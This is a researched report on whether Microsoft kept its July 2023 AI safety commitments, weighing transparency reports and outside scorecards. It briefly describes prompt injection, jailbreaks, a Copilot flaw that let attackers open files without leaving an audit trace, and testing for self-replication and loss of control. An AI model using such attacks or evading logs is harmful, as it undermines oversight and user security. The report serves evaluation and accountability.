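# Microsoft's July 2023 voluntary AI safety commitments and whether they were kept

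## What Microsoft promised in July 2023

In July 2023 Microsoft made two overlapping sets of promises about the safety of its AI. It accepted eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House had negotiated with seven AI companies, and it published fourteen commitments of its own. Neither set is law. At the time, Microsoft trained some AI models itself and also sold access through its Azure cloud to models from its close partner OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Several of the promises differ depending on which company built the model.

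President Biden announced the White House commitments on 21 July. *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*, by David Smith of the *Guardian*, lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the company leaders in the Roosevelt Room. The others came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI. Biden told them that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, regulations and oversight. The same day, Brad Smith endorsed all the commitments in a blog post, Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), and added that the company was "independently committing to several others". He linked to a thirteen-page document dated 19 July, Microsoft's *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), which gives the details.

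### The eight White House commitments

Under the text of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the seven companies undertook to:

1. red-team their models, with internal and external testers, for misuse, societal harm and national security risks;
2. share information about safety risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against hackers and insiders;
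4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. help users recognize AI-generated audio and visual content, through watermarks or records of origin;
6. publish their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses;
7. prioritize research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build advanced systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

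Red teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The White House listed what the testers should look at: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias. It did not say what a company must do with a bad result. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written at the time, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of the research group GovAI found no explicit link between red-teaming results and the decision to release a model.

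The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues comes into force. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them and no one to monitor them. Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) noted the day they were announced that they didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, observed that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliges a company to publish anything about its compliance. The first commitment requires companies to disclose their red-teaming procedures, but through those same reports. A company could therefore keep or ignore most of the commitments without outsiders being able to tell.

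### Which models counted

Where a commitment mentions particular models, a scope clause limits it to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already on the market. The limit applies to the commitments on red teaming, model weights, bounties, provenance and public reporting, which all refer to models or systems in scope. It does not apply to the other three commitments.

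The commitments therefore did not apply to new systems that were no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently not to narrow-purpose systems either. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed this out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The word "current" allows two readings. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level, and most major models of later years exceed it. If it moves with the industry, only a model more powerful than every rival at its release counts, and those five commitments would never apply to a company whose models always ranked second. The phrase "currently released models", followed by a list of names, favors the fixed reading, but the White House did not specify which it meant.

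The White House then changed the test for which models are covered, when eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. Its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". The text for this second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers a model if it is more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This is a much lower bar for a company behind the frontier, because a new model that beats the company's own best is covered even when rivals sell better ones. The September text is looser in other respects. It applies the red-teaming topics only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and it makes information sharing subject to privacy law and contracts.

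The difference matters more for Microsoft than for OpenAI or Google. In mid-2023 Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-4 to its customers, and its July document referred to highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future". The first such model would be in scope almost automatically under the September clause, but might never be under the July clause if that clause is read as a moving standard. Microsoft signed in July, and the September text does not explicitly extend the new test to the first seven companies. In the full version of their paper, Wang and colleagues worked around this problem by scoring each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, and conceded that other models might be in scope too.

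### Microsoft's fourteen commitments

Microsoft's own document has no general scope clause of this kind. It covers ordinary products as well as frontier models, and in places it is much more exact. Much of it wasn't new. Microsoft had already offered the White House an annual report, independent red teams for high-risk systems and support for licensing in its May 2023 white paper, *Governing AI*. The fourteen commitments fall into three groups, according to whether Microsoft promised to do something itself and, if so, whether an outsider could find out if it had done it. Several mix public and internal steps, so they are grouped by their main duty.

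| Group | No. | What Microsoft promised | What decides the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own conduct, outsiders can check | 2 | Join other leading developers in a forum on evaluation standards | Membership is visible; the promised progress update is for the White House, not the public |
| Own conduct, outsiders can check | 3 | Use provenance tools on AI-generated content | "mark and sign" images from two named products |
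| Own conduct, outsiders can check | 10 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and document each system's capabilities and limits | Documents for Microsoft's own models must give "summarized results of red teaming" |
| Own conduct, outsiders can check | 11 | Give outside academics more access to models | Access is visible; "increase investment" needs a baseline, and Microsoft gave none |
| Own conduct, outsiders can check | 12 | Work with the National Science Foundation on a pilot for a shared national AI research resource | Microsoft promised only to "explore" taking part |
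| Own conduct, outsiders can check | 13 | Publish a transparency report | "annual" |
| Own conduct, outsiders cannot check | 1 | Red-team high-risk systems before deployment | Summaries go to "key stakeholders as appropriate" |
| Own conduct, outsiders cannot check | 4 | Implement the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and attest to it | Customers see the attestation in their contracts; implementation is internal |
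| Own conduct, outsiders cannot check | 5 | Build safety into high-risk models and applications | A "safety plan" before training, with no duty to publish it |
| Own conduct, outsiders cannot check | 6 | Find and reduce cybersecurity risks in AI products | Many internal controls, some only "where applicable" |
| Own conduct, outsiders cannot check | 7 | Join an exchange of information on threats to highly capable models | The exchange must be "approved", but Microsoft did not name an approver |
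| Support for action by others | 8 | A licensing regime for highly capable models | "support the development" |
| Support for action by others | 9 | Know-your-customer rules for AI services | "support the development" |
| Support for action by others | 14 | A national registry of high-risk AI systems | "support the development" |

### Testers, safety plans and security

Commitment 1 differs between the summary and the detail. In the summary, Microsoft promised that high-risk systems would be tested before deployment by people "independent of the product teams building those systems", which could include Microsoft employees from other teams.

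The detailed text sets different testing requirements for different systems. For OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft promised to refer customers to OpenAI's own red-teaming results. For high-risk applications, it required only that testers come from outside the product team, a practice it took from the financial services industry. But for any "new and highly capable" foundation model that Microsoft trains itself, it promised that "one or more independent experts, external to Microsoft" would test the model before release. Those tests must cover dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

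This is probably the strictest promise in the document, and Microsoft made it in July 2023 for models it had yet to train. In May the company had listed testing by external experts among the requirements for a future license; now it promised such tests without waiting for a law. The promise's strength depends on what "highly capable" means. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft applied the phrase to the small number of models that are very advanced "and in some cases, redefining the frontier", and left the exact threshold for later work. Microsoft therefore decides for itself whether one of its models qualifies. But its own example was GPT-4, so it would be hard to exclude a later Microsoft model that is at least as capable.

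Microsoft promised to share the results of the external tests with "key stakeholders", which it did not define. It partly made up for this in commitment 10, where it promised documentation for the foundation models it trains, including intended and unsupported uses and a summary of red-teaming results. If Microsoft released such a model without that summary, an outsider could count that as a breach of commitment 10 but still wouldn't know whether the tests took place.

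Under commitment 5, Microsoft promised to produce a safety plan for each highly capable model "ahead of commencing model training", including the safeguards it would apply during training. Most of the White House list instead concerns what a company does before it releases a model, when the model already exists and someone could steal or misuse it. Commitment 5 also includes "safety brakes" for any system in which a highly capable model controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The system must be able to disengage or shut down if it behaves in unintended ways.

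Commitment 4 concerns the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and warns that the actions under them "do not constitute a checklist". "Implementing" the framework is therefore a matter of degree, and Microsoft would be attesting to its own judgment of how far it had done so. The commitment was also less definite than Microsoft's statement in May that it would work "over the summer" to implement the framework for all its AI services, since in July it committed only to "moving forward to ensure implementation".

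The cybersecurity commitment is the longest, with about twenty items. Microsoft promised to encrypt model weights in storage and in transit where applicable, to watch for data theft by insiders and outsiders, and to put stricter controls around highly capable models. These promises overlap with the White House commitment on model weights. Almost all of the cybersecurity work happens out of public view, but a few items produce public records, including vulnerability disclosures and an updated guide for ranking the severity of AI security flaws.

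### The promises with dates

Only three of the fourteen commitments come with a date or a fixed rhythm.

One promise was to automatically attach a record of origin to images from Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator. The records would follow the technical standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. Software that follows the standard attaches a manifest to each file, which C2PA defines as a set of statements about the content's origin, digitally signed so that anyone can check whether someone has altered them. Microsoft wrote that it expected to complete the engineering "by the end of 2023", which is strictly a forecast. The promise was also narrower than the service Microsoft had announced in May, which would mark videos as well as images. The detailed July text mentions only images, although its heading still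 refers to "audio-visual content".

Commitment 2 contains the second date, the end of 2023. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI promised to work with federal agencies on a forum that would recommend standards for testing AI models and reducing large-scale risks. The standards were to be "clear, definite, and capable of being evaluated independently by third parties". The four companies would give the White House a progress update at the end of that year. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, five days after the White House event. Whether they gave the update is harder to establish, because they promised it only to the White House.

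The third is the yearly transparency report, for which Microsoft set no starting date. Microsoft promised that the report would cover how its governance systems work and develop, and would include case studies and, "as appropriate", cybersecurity information. It did not promise to address each of the fourteen commitments individually. The reports it has published since are its main account of its own progress.

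### Licenses, customer checks and a registry

In the last group of commitments, Microsoft promised only to support rules that governments would have to make. The largest was a licensing regime, which the company had already proposed. On 25 May, Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that Brad Smith had called for a new government agency and for licenses covering powerful models and the data centers that run them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for model licensing earlier that month.

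In the July version a new regulator would first set a threshold, so that only the most advanced models need a license. Microsoft thought the threshold could rest on computing power or on measured capabilities. It preferred capabilities as the more durable test, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Above the threshold, a developer would have to:

- notify the regulator before a large training run;
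- assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities;
- have internal and external experts test it at several checkpoints before release;
- limit deployment according to the risk they find, and keep monitoring afterwards.

Microsoft argued that effective enforcement would also have to reach the data centers where developers build and run these models. The May paper called these centers "an effective control point", because the most advanced models need huge amounts of computing power and specialized chips. Microsoft therefore wanted AI data center operators to be licensed as well, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and perhaps export controls. It also raised the possibility that operators would report any use of computing power large enough to suggest a major training run.

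Microsoft is itself one of the largest such operators, so it had a stake in what it was supporting. The Associated Press reported that some experts and smaller competitors worried that rules of the kind under discussion would favor OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller firms could not bear the cost. In the May paper, Microsoft had tried to address part of this concern by saying that a developer could build and license its own data center and that an operator would not need to be a giant cloud company, but this does little about the cost.

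The know-your-customer proposal borrows from rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Microsoft extended the idea to three duties. Developers of powerful models would know the cloud on which their models run. For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with the customer would know the customer's identity. Labels would let the public know which content comes from AI. Smith asked for the same three duties in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his later testimony on a Senate framework for AI law.

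The registry would be a federal website where anyone could look up a high-risk AI system and read, in language for non-specialists, how its operator uses it and what safety measures apply. Microsoft pointed to Amsterdam's public register of algorithms as a model, and offered to help draft the template and pass it on to customers. It did not offer to publish such entries for its own high-risk systems in the meantime. Likewise, the duties that licensing would place on developers would bind Microsoft only once Congress or an agency had acted, except where it had separately promised something similar, as with external testers. Until then, these three commitments can be judged only by what Microsoft asks lawmakers to do.

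## What Microsoft has reported about its own progress

Since July 2023 Microsoft has published a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit (October 2023), three transparency reports (May 2024, June 2025 and September 2026) and a policy for its most advanced models, the Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025, updated in early 2026). None gives a full list of the fourteen commitments with the status of each. The summit paper does this in part, but it covers only the first three months. The 2025 report is organized by the stages of building and releasing AI products, and in the 2026 report Microsoft does not mention the July 2023 commitments. Readers have to match the commitments to the evidence themselves. Where they find no evidence, they can't tell whether Microsoft failed to act or just didn't report on the subject.

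### The October 2023 summit paper

Before the summit, the UK government asked for information about nine areas of AI safety practice. Microsoft's reply, *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), starts each area by listing the relevant White House commitments and Microsoft's own. These lists show which areas relate to each commitment, but the text under each heading does not address the commitments one by one.

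Much of the paper describes arrangements that predate the commitments. Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the review process of a joint Deployment Safety Board, which examines frontier models before release if they cross capability thresholds that Microsoft did not disclose. The board had already reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

Some of the work was new. In October 2023 Microsoft launched a bug bounty for AI products, starting with the AI features in Bing, with awards of up to $15,000. It had also recently issued a guide for ranking the severity of AI security flaws. Both are public and bear directly on the White House commitment on bounties and on Microsoft's cybersecurity commitment. Microsoft reported only preparation for external testing of its own future models, saying it was "building out external red-teaming capacity" to be ready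 for them.

The evidence on model weights is much weaker. Microsoft described its encryption and its stricter controls for highly capable models in almost the same words as in the July promise. The footnote cites the July document itself, so Microsoft gave no separate evidence that it had kept the promise.

The paper also repeated Microsoft's support for licensing highly capable models, this time under a "globally coordinated" regime. Microsoft does not mention such a regime in its 2026 report.

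### Whether the reports are annual

Microsoft published its first transparency report in May 2024, a little over nine months after promising it. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) followed about 13 months later, on 20 June 2025, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) about 14 months after that, on 1 September 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the blog post announcing the latest report, calls it the "third annual" one.

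The reports have been annual in the sense of one per calendar year, but the second and third were a month or two late if "annual" means every twelve months. The delays are small, although two more gaps of 14 months would leave 2028 without a report.

The gap between reporting periods is a bigger problem for anyone trying to follow progress. In 2025 Microsoft counted its reviews of generative AI for calendar year 2024, and in 2026 it counted those from July 2025 to June 2026, so neither count includes the first half of 2025.

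Both later reports describe Microsoft's governance and include case studies, as the company had promised. The case studies range from small language models to a tool that drafts radiology reports.

### What the activity counts show

| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI cases before release | More than 1,300 (2024) | Nearly 2,500 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
| Sensitive Use cases | No total beside the share involving generative AI, 77% (2024) | More than 450 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
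| Operations by Microsoft's AI Red Team | 67 (2024) | More than 100 (2025) |

A Sensitive Use is one that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A special team reviews these cases. Microsoft says the team has handled more than 1,900 since 2019, so it handled almost a quarter of them in the latest twelve months.

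The numbers are good evidence that Microsoft runs a review process and uses it constantly, since nearly 2,500 cases a year is about ten every working day. It is hard to judge from them how strict the process is, because a team that approved every case could publish the same total as one that stopped hundreds. Microsoft does not report how many releases its reviewers blocked, delayed or sent back for changes.

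Microsoft describes the 2,500 in different places as reviews, cases that teams "submitted", and releases, so it isn't clear what was counted. The difference matters because some submitted cases may never have reached the public. The rise from 1,300 is also hard to interpret, because it could come from more products, wider coverage or new rules. Microsoft did change the rules. Employees now answer a few factual questions about their product, and an automatic system assigns the requirements that match its risk.

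Commitment 1 covers high-risk systems, so the useful figure would be the share of those systems that an independent team tested. The AI Red Team works independently of the product teams, but a total of 100 operations doesn't give that share. In 2025 Microsoft said the team had tested every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service in 2024 and every release of its own Phi models. This claim is more useful than a total because a single untested model would disprove it. The 2026 report has the larger total but no similar statement about coverage.

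The case studies in Microsoft's reports include some findings, but not consistently. In 2025 Microsoft disclosed that a Phi-4 model inferred sensitive attributes from people's voices in 27% of test prompts, and that a safety instruction cut this to 0.4%. In 2026 it described its check of more than 2,000 images from a new image model mostly in words rather than figures, saying that it found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful.

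Microsoft is more open about problems that surface after release. Its security response center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Of those cases, 28% turned out not to be vulnerabilities, 21.3% concerned disclosure of information and 13% concerned harm from AI output. Microsoft warns that the data are noisy and show only rough proportions. It also describes a flaw, found by outside researchers, that let attackers use its Copilot assistant to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to harm customers. There is no comparable breakdown of what its own reviewers caught before release.

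The documentation counts are easier to verify because the documents are public. In its 2025 report, Microsoft said it had published 40 Transparency Notes since 2019, which explain what its AI platform services can and cannot do. It added 20 "cards" for applications and platforms in 2026. The notes and cards are relevant to commitment 10, but that commitment also requires red-teaming summaries for Microsoft's own models, and a count of documents doesn't show whether Microsoft provided them.

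### Outside testers and government agreements

In the year before the 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming. It also worked with eight firms and government research institutes that specialize in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Commitment 1 requires this kind of expertise for a new, highly capable Microsoft model, and the work is an advance on Microsoft's 2023 preparations.

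But to check the commitment, an outsider would need to know which models these experts tested, whether they tested them before release, and what they found. Microsoft doesn't name the eighteen organizations or say which models each one tested.

In May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with two government testing bodies. One is a memorandum of understanding with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The other is a collaboration agreement with the UK AI Security Institute. According to Microsoft, the agreements let evaluators with national security expertise examine its models and systems, including by trying to bypass their safeguards.

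Both agreements also cover research. With CAISI, Microsoft is working on better tests for three weaknesses:

- prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack an AI system;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules;
- failure to follow safety instructions where the stakes are high.

The British agreement includes research on cybersecurity and on the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. These agreements make government testing possible, but Microsoft does not report any results from such tests. The agreements also came almost three years after the White House commitments, so they provide no evidence about the models Microsoft released before then.

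The Frontier Model Forum is a plausible match for Commitment 7, on exchanging information about threats. Its members announced an information-sharing agreement in 2025, and Microsoft reports that they have used it. Microsoft gives no example of what they shared and does not say whether this arrangement is the "approved" exchange it had in mind in 2023.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft traces the framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that it and fifteen other organizations made in May 2024. The framework did not come from the July 2023 promises, but it is still relevant because it deals with the same kind of model as the strictest of them.

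Under the framework, Microsoft watches for advanced capabilities that someone could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. It then assesses and reduces the risks so that it can deploy models safely. This public policy supports commitment 5, on building safety into high-risk models. However, commitment 5 also requires a safety plan before training begins, and Microsoft's summary of the framework does not mention one.

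In early 2026 Microsoft revised the framework, partly to match new regulation. Microsoft describes the revision in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, it says it updated the framework "to address loss of control risks", meaning the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In another, it says the revision clarifies how it tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, and that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If the second description is right, Microsoft was already tracking these risks, and the revision improved transparency about existing practice but added no new safeguard. Microsoft also disclosed more in the revised text about red teaming and its work with outside evaluators.

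### Records of origin on images

In the October paper, Microsoft wrote that Bing Image Creator already disclosed automatically that its images were AI-generated. Microsoft still described C2PA signing for Designer and Bing Image Creator as a plan, about two months before its target date for C2PA records.

The main evidence that Microsoft met the deadline is a sentence it published in June 2025. Microsoft wrote that "by 2023" it was automatically attaching C2PA records to all content from DALL-E, OpenAI's family of image generators, in the Azure OpenAI Service, Bing Image Creator, Copilot, Designer and Paint. The promise covered only two products. "By 2023" is vague for an end-of-year deadline, but it is more consistent with meeting the deadline than missing it. Outsiders can use a public tool to check an image for a C2PA record, but checking a new image today doesn't show what Microsoft's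 software did in December 2023.

In May 2024, Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn began showing users the C2PA records attached to some AI-generated images and videos. LinkedIn later extended this to all images and videos in its feed that carry signed records.

Microsoft's 2026 report doesn't establish whether every image from MAI-Image-2, a newer model in Bing Image Creator, carries a record. The 2025 statement covers DALL-E, but Microsoft built MAI-Image-2 itself and added it later. In 2026 Microsoft wrote of combining the records with watermarks, and of "scaling readiness" to mark AI content and attach records across "relevant" products. Being ready to mark content is a weaker claim than the earlier one, that Microsoft marked all content.

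### The update to the White House

The progress update that Microsoft and three other companies owed the White House was also due at the end of 2023. Microsoft reported that, by the time of the summit paper, the Frontier Model Forum had collected case studies on red teaming and was working on a process for companies to disclose dangerous capabilities to one another. The four companies could have included this work in their update, but the work does not show that they sent one. Microsoft does not mention the update in 2026, but it had not promised to tell the public about it.

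### The NIST framework and customer contracts

Microsoft has used the vocabulary of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework in its reporting since 2023. It used the names of the framework's four functions throughout the summit paper to show how it was carrying out its commitment, and as headings in its 2025 and 2026 reports. In 2026 Microsoft wrote that it aligns its work with these functions. This shows that the framework has shaped how Microsoft organizes and describes its work, but it doesn't show which of the framework's many recommended actions Microsoft takes for which products.

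Commitment 4 also promised customers an attestation, which Microsoft does not mention in the 2026 report. In 2025 Microsoft described terms in its enterprise contracts for AI services, but those terms bind the customer, for example by requiring human oversight and forbidding harmful uses. Checking for an attestation that binds Microsoft would mean reading the contracts themselves.

The one outside check on related work is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, was certified in early 2025, and by 2026 Microsoft listed nine certified products. Each certification involves an independent auditor, which is more than Microsoft promised in 2023, but the auditor checks a different standard from the one in the promise.

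### Access for researchers

Commitment 11 was to give academics outside Microsoft more access to models. By October 2023 Microsoft had selected 125 projects from 75 institutions in 13 countries for a program that lets researchers use advanced models on Azure. In 2025 it launched another program, which supports 12 research projects on AI agents. In 2026 it began giving unrestricted funding to 18 university labs that study AI safety and security.

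Academics do have access, but it is unclear whether Microsoft has increased its investment, as it also promised. The drop from 125 projects to twelve does not necessarily mean that investment fell, because the second program builds on the first and Microsoft does not give a 2026 budget for either.

Microsoft promised to "explore" taking part in the pilot for a National AI Research Resource, and it did more than that. By the 2025 report, it had committed $20 million in Azure computing credits and made 38 grants, for work on subjects such as protein design, agriculture and AI safety. In 2026 Microsoft described a new partnership track that gives scientists its Discovery platform, which uses AI agents to speed up research. It did not update the number of grants or say how much of the $20 million researchers had used.

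## What outside assessors found

The most thorough outside check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. It scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Microsoft met 22 of the 30 tests, or 73.3%, placing fourth behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%). The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

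Microsoft scored well compared with the other signatories. It is harder to tell how many promises it kept, because some of the points it received rest on thin evidence, and some of the points it missed don't show that it failed to act.

### How the scoring worked

The White House text describes what companies should do but gives no criteria for judging whether they did it. Wang and colleagues therefore split it into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and wrote rules for scoring each one. For example, a company got the point for external red teaming only if it described an organized exercise with independent experts, so a bug bounty did not count.

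The assessors accepted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They began with each company's main documents, such as model documentation, safety policies and transparency reports, then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything they had missed. If they did not find enough evidence for an indicator, they scored it zero.

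Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four researchers settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but about half of the final scores are ones, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, while only one indicator separates each of the top four companies from the next, so the order of the top four means little. Microsoft's lead of six indicators over the average is more reliable.

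A higher figure for Microsoft, 83.3%, is also in circulation. It comes from the text of the first preprint, from August 2025, but the preprint's table of indicators gives 73%. The published version corrects the text. Another table in the preprint gives 74% because it averages the percentages for the eight commitments, so the two bounty indicators count as much as the seven on public reporting.

### Where Microsoft gained and lost points

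| White House commitment | Met | What Microsoft missed, and the researchers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 1 of 3 | External red teaming: Microsoft reported building capacity for it, but did not make clear whether outside experts had tested its models. Coverage of risks: its testing framework, PyRIT, did not cover model autonomy and self-replication |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | Sharing with government: Microsoft sells services to federal agencies, but disclosed no channel for sharing safety information about its own models |
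| Model-weight security | 2 of 3 | Insider threat detection: Microsoft described no such program for its Phi models or AI services |
| Bug bounties | 2 of 2 | None |
| Provenance | 4 of 4 | None |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | Safety evaluations: the report on its Phi-4 model has none for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Societal risks: no evidence found |
| Societal-risk research | 3 of 4 | Empowering trust and safety teams: Microsoft has a responsible AI council, but the researchers found no evidence that it empowers such a team |
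| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI: a series with the comedian Trevor Noah was a one-time effort |
| **Total** | **22 of 30** | |

Five of these eight indicators were missed by almost every company. None met the one on helping citizens understand AI, only Anthropic met the one on insider threats, and the ones on risk coverage, sharing with government, and trust and safety teams were each met by only two companies.

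Microsoft's failure to get the point for external red teaming is more telling. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got it. So did the much smaller Cohere and Stability AI, just for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. External red teaming is also the subject of Microsoft's strictest promise.

Some of the points Microsoft earned rest on weak evidence. It received its three points for information sharing for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues did not require evidence that Microsoft had shared anything.

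Microsoft got both points for protecting model weights based on its October 2023 summit paper, which says little about weights beyond restating the July promise. The researchers also seem to have judged Microsoft more leniently here than Anthropic. To earn the point for restricting access, a company must have controls specific to model weights. According to the preprint's appendix, Anthropic missed the point because its policy did not specifically mention weights, while Microsoft got it for controlling access to its "AI technology".

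The full score on provenance has better support, since Microsoft was attaching records of origin to images and watermarking some synthetic speech. But fourteen of the sixteen companies got all four points, many of them automatically because their main models produce no images or audio.

Microsoft also earned several points for work it began before July 2023, such as running an internal red team and helping to found C2PA. The score therefore measures how well Microsoft's conduct fits the commitments, but not how much the commitments changed that conduct.

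### What a zero means

A zero could mean that Microsoft did not do something, did it without publishing evidence, or published evidence the researchers didn't find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept commitments without saying so, but they think it is fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because these were prominent public promises and the companies say they support transparency. They also accept that some secrecy is reasonable, for instance about how a company detects insiders who might steal model weights.

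The zero for risk coverage is weak evidence for another reason. Microsoft's own testers could look for self-replication even if PyRIT, the public framework Microsoft released for automating red teaming, has no category for it.

Not disclosing something breaks a commitment in itself only under public reporting, where Microsoft promised to publish. Two of Microsoft's eight zero scores are in that category, but whether they are breaches depends on the model. The researchers chose Phi-4 as Microsoft's flagship. It is a small language model that is arguably outside the July scope clause, which covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier. If so, Microsoft had not promised a public report on Phi-4 and broke no promise by leaving out the two items. Its five points for public reporting would also be for things it had not promised to do for that model.

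The choice of Phi-4 also leaves out the OpenAI models that Microsoft was selling through Azure. This is reasonable because OpenAI gets its own score, but it means readers can learn little from the reporting score about the most powerful models Microsoft offered its customers.

The study covers the White House list, not Microsoft's fourteen commitments. None of its 30 indicators concerns an annual transparency report, a safety plan before training, an attestation to customers about the NIST framework or support for licensing. But the two lists overlap in places. Microsoft got a point because its technical report on Phi-4 describes red-teaming results, and commitment 10 requires such a summary for the models Microsoft trains. This is evidence that Microsoft kept that part of the commitment for at least one model.

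### Two reviews from 2024

For the commitments' first anniversary, about five months before Wang and colleagues' cut-off date, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of technical measures such as red teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, reporting by outsiders and public reporting.

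Heikkilä relied only on the companies' brief replies and comments from outside researchers, and she did not score the companies. One of the experts, Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw some good practices in the companies' own products. But she judged the companies "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights. Her judgment applied to the companies as a group, not to Microsoft in particular.

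Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article from the same period, has more to say about Microsoft. It relies largely on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI developers for the website AI Lab Watch. He made two criticisms of the company:

- Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the White House had listed self-replication among the risks to test for.
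- Microsoft's bug bounty, like those of Google and Meta, excluded important safety problems, such as jailbreaks and getting a model to help with misuse.

Meta replied that it did not test for self-replication specifically but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. The article includes no reply from Microsoft.

Wang and colleagues later reached the same result on self-replication, also from public material. The two assessments show that Microsoft disclosed no self-replication tests in 2024, but they don't establish that it ran none. On the bug bounty, however, Stein-Perlman's criticism is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's full score.

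### Does the bug bounty cover unsafe behavior?

Companies could meet the White House commitment either by setting up bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" or by including AI systems in their existing bounty programs. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that Microsoft's program technically complied, and that the wording was so loose that even a bounty excluding many problems with models would arguably comply.

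Wang and colleagues turned the two options into two indicators, so a company that chose only one got half marks. Microsoft got both points, one for launching an AI bounty in 2023 and one for its Copilot bounty, but these appear to be the same program. According to the revision history of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the program started on 12 October 2023 and took its current name in February 2025.

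Under the criteria for the first of these points, a bounty should also encourage people to report safety issues, and Stein-Perlman's objection matters most here. Microsoft's terms in December 2024, around the cut-off date, excluded prompt injections that affected only the attacker. Many jailbreaks fit that description, because the person who gets around the safety rules is also the one who sees the result.

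The exclusion remains in the current terms, which Microsoft last revised in April 2026. They also exclude "content-related issues", a category that Microsoft defines in a separate document. It includes hate speech and inappropriate language, but also two much more serious problems:

- output about the harmful use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that reveals information not readily available to the public;
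- output that greatly reduces the effort or expertise someone needs to do harm.

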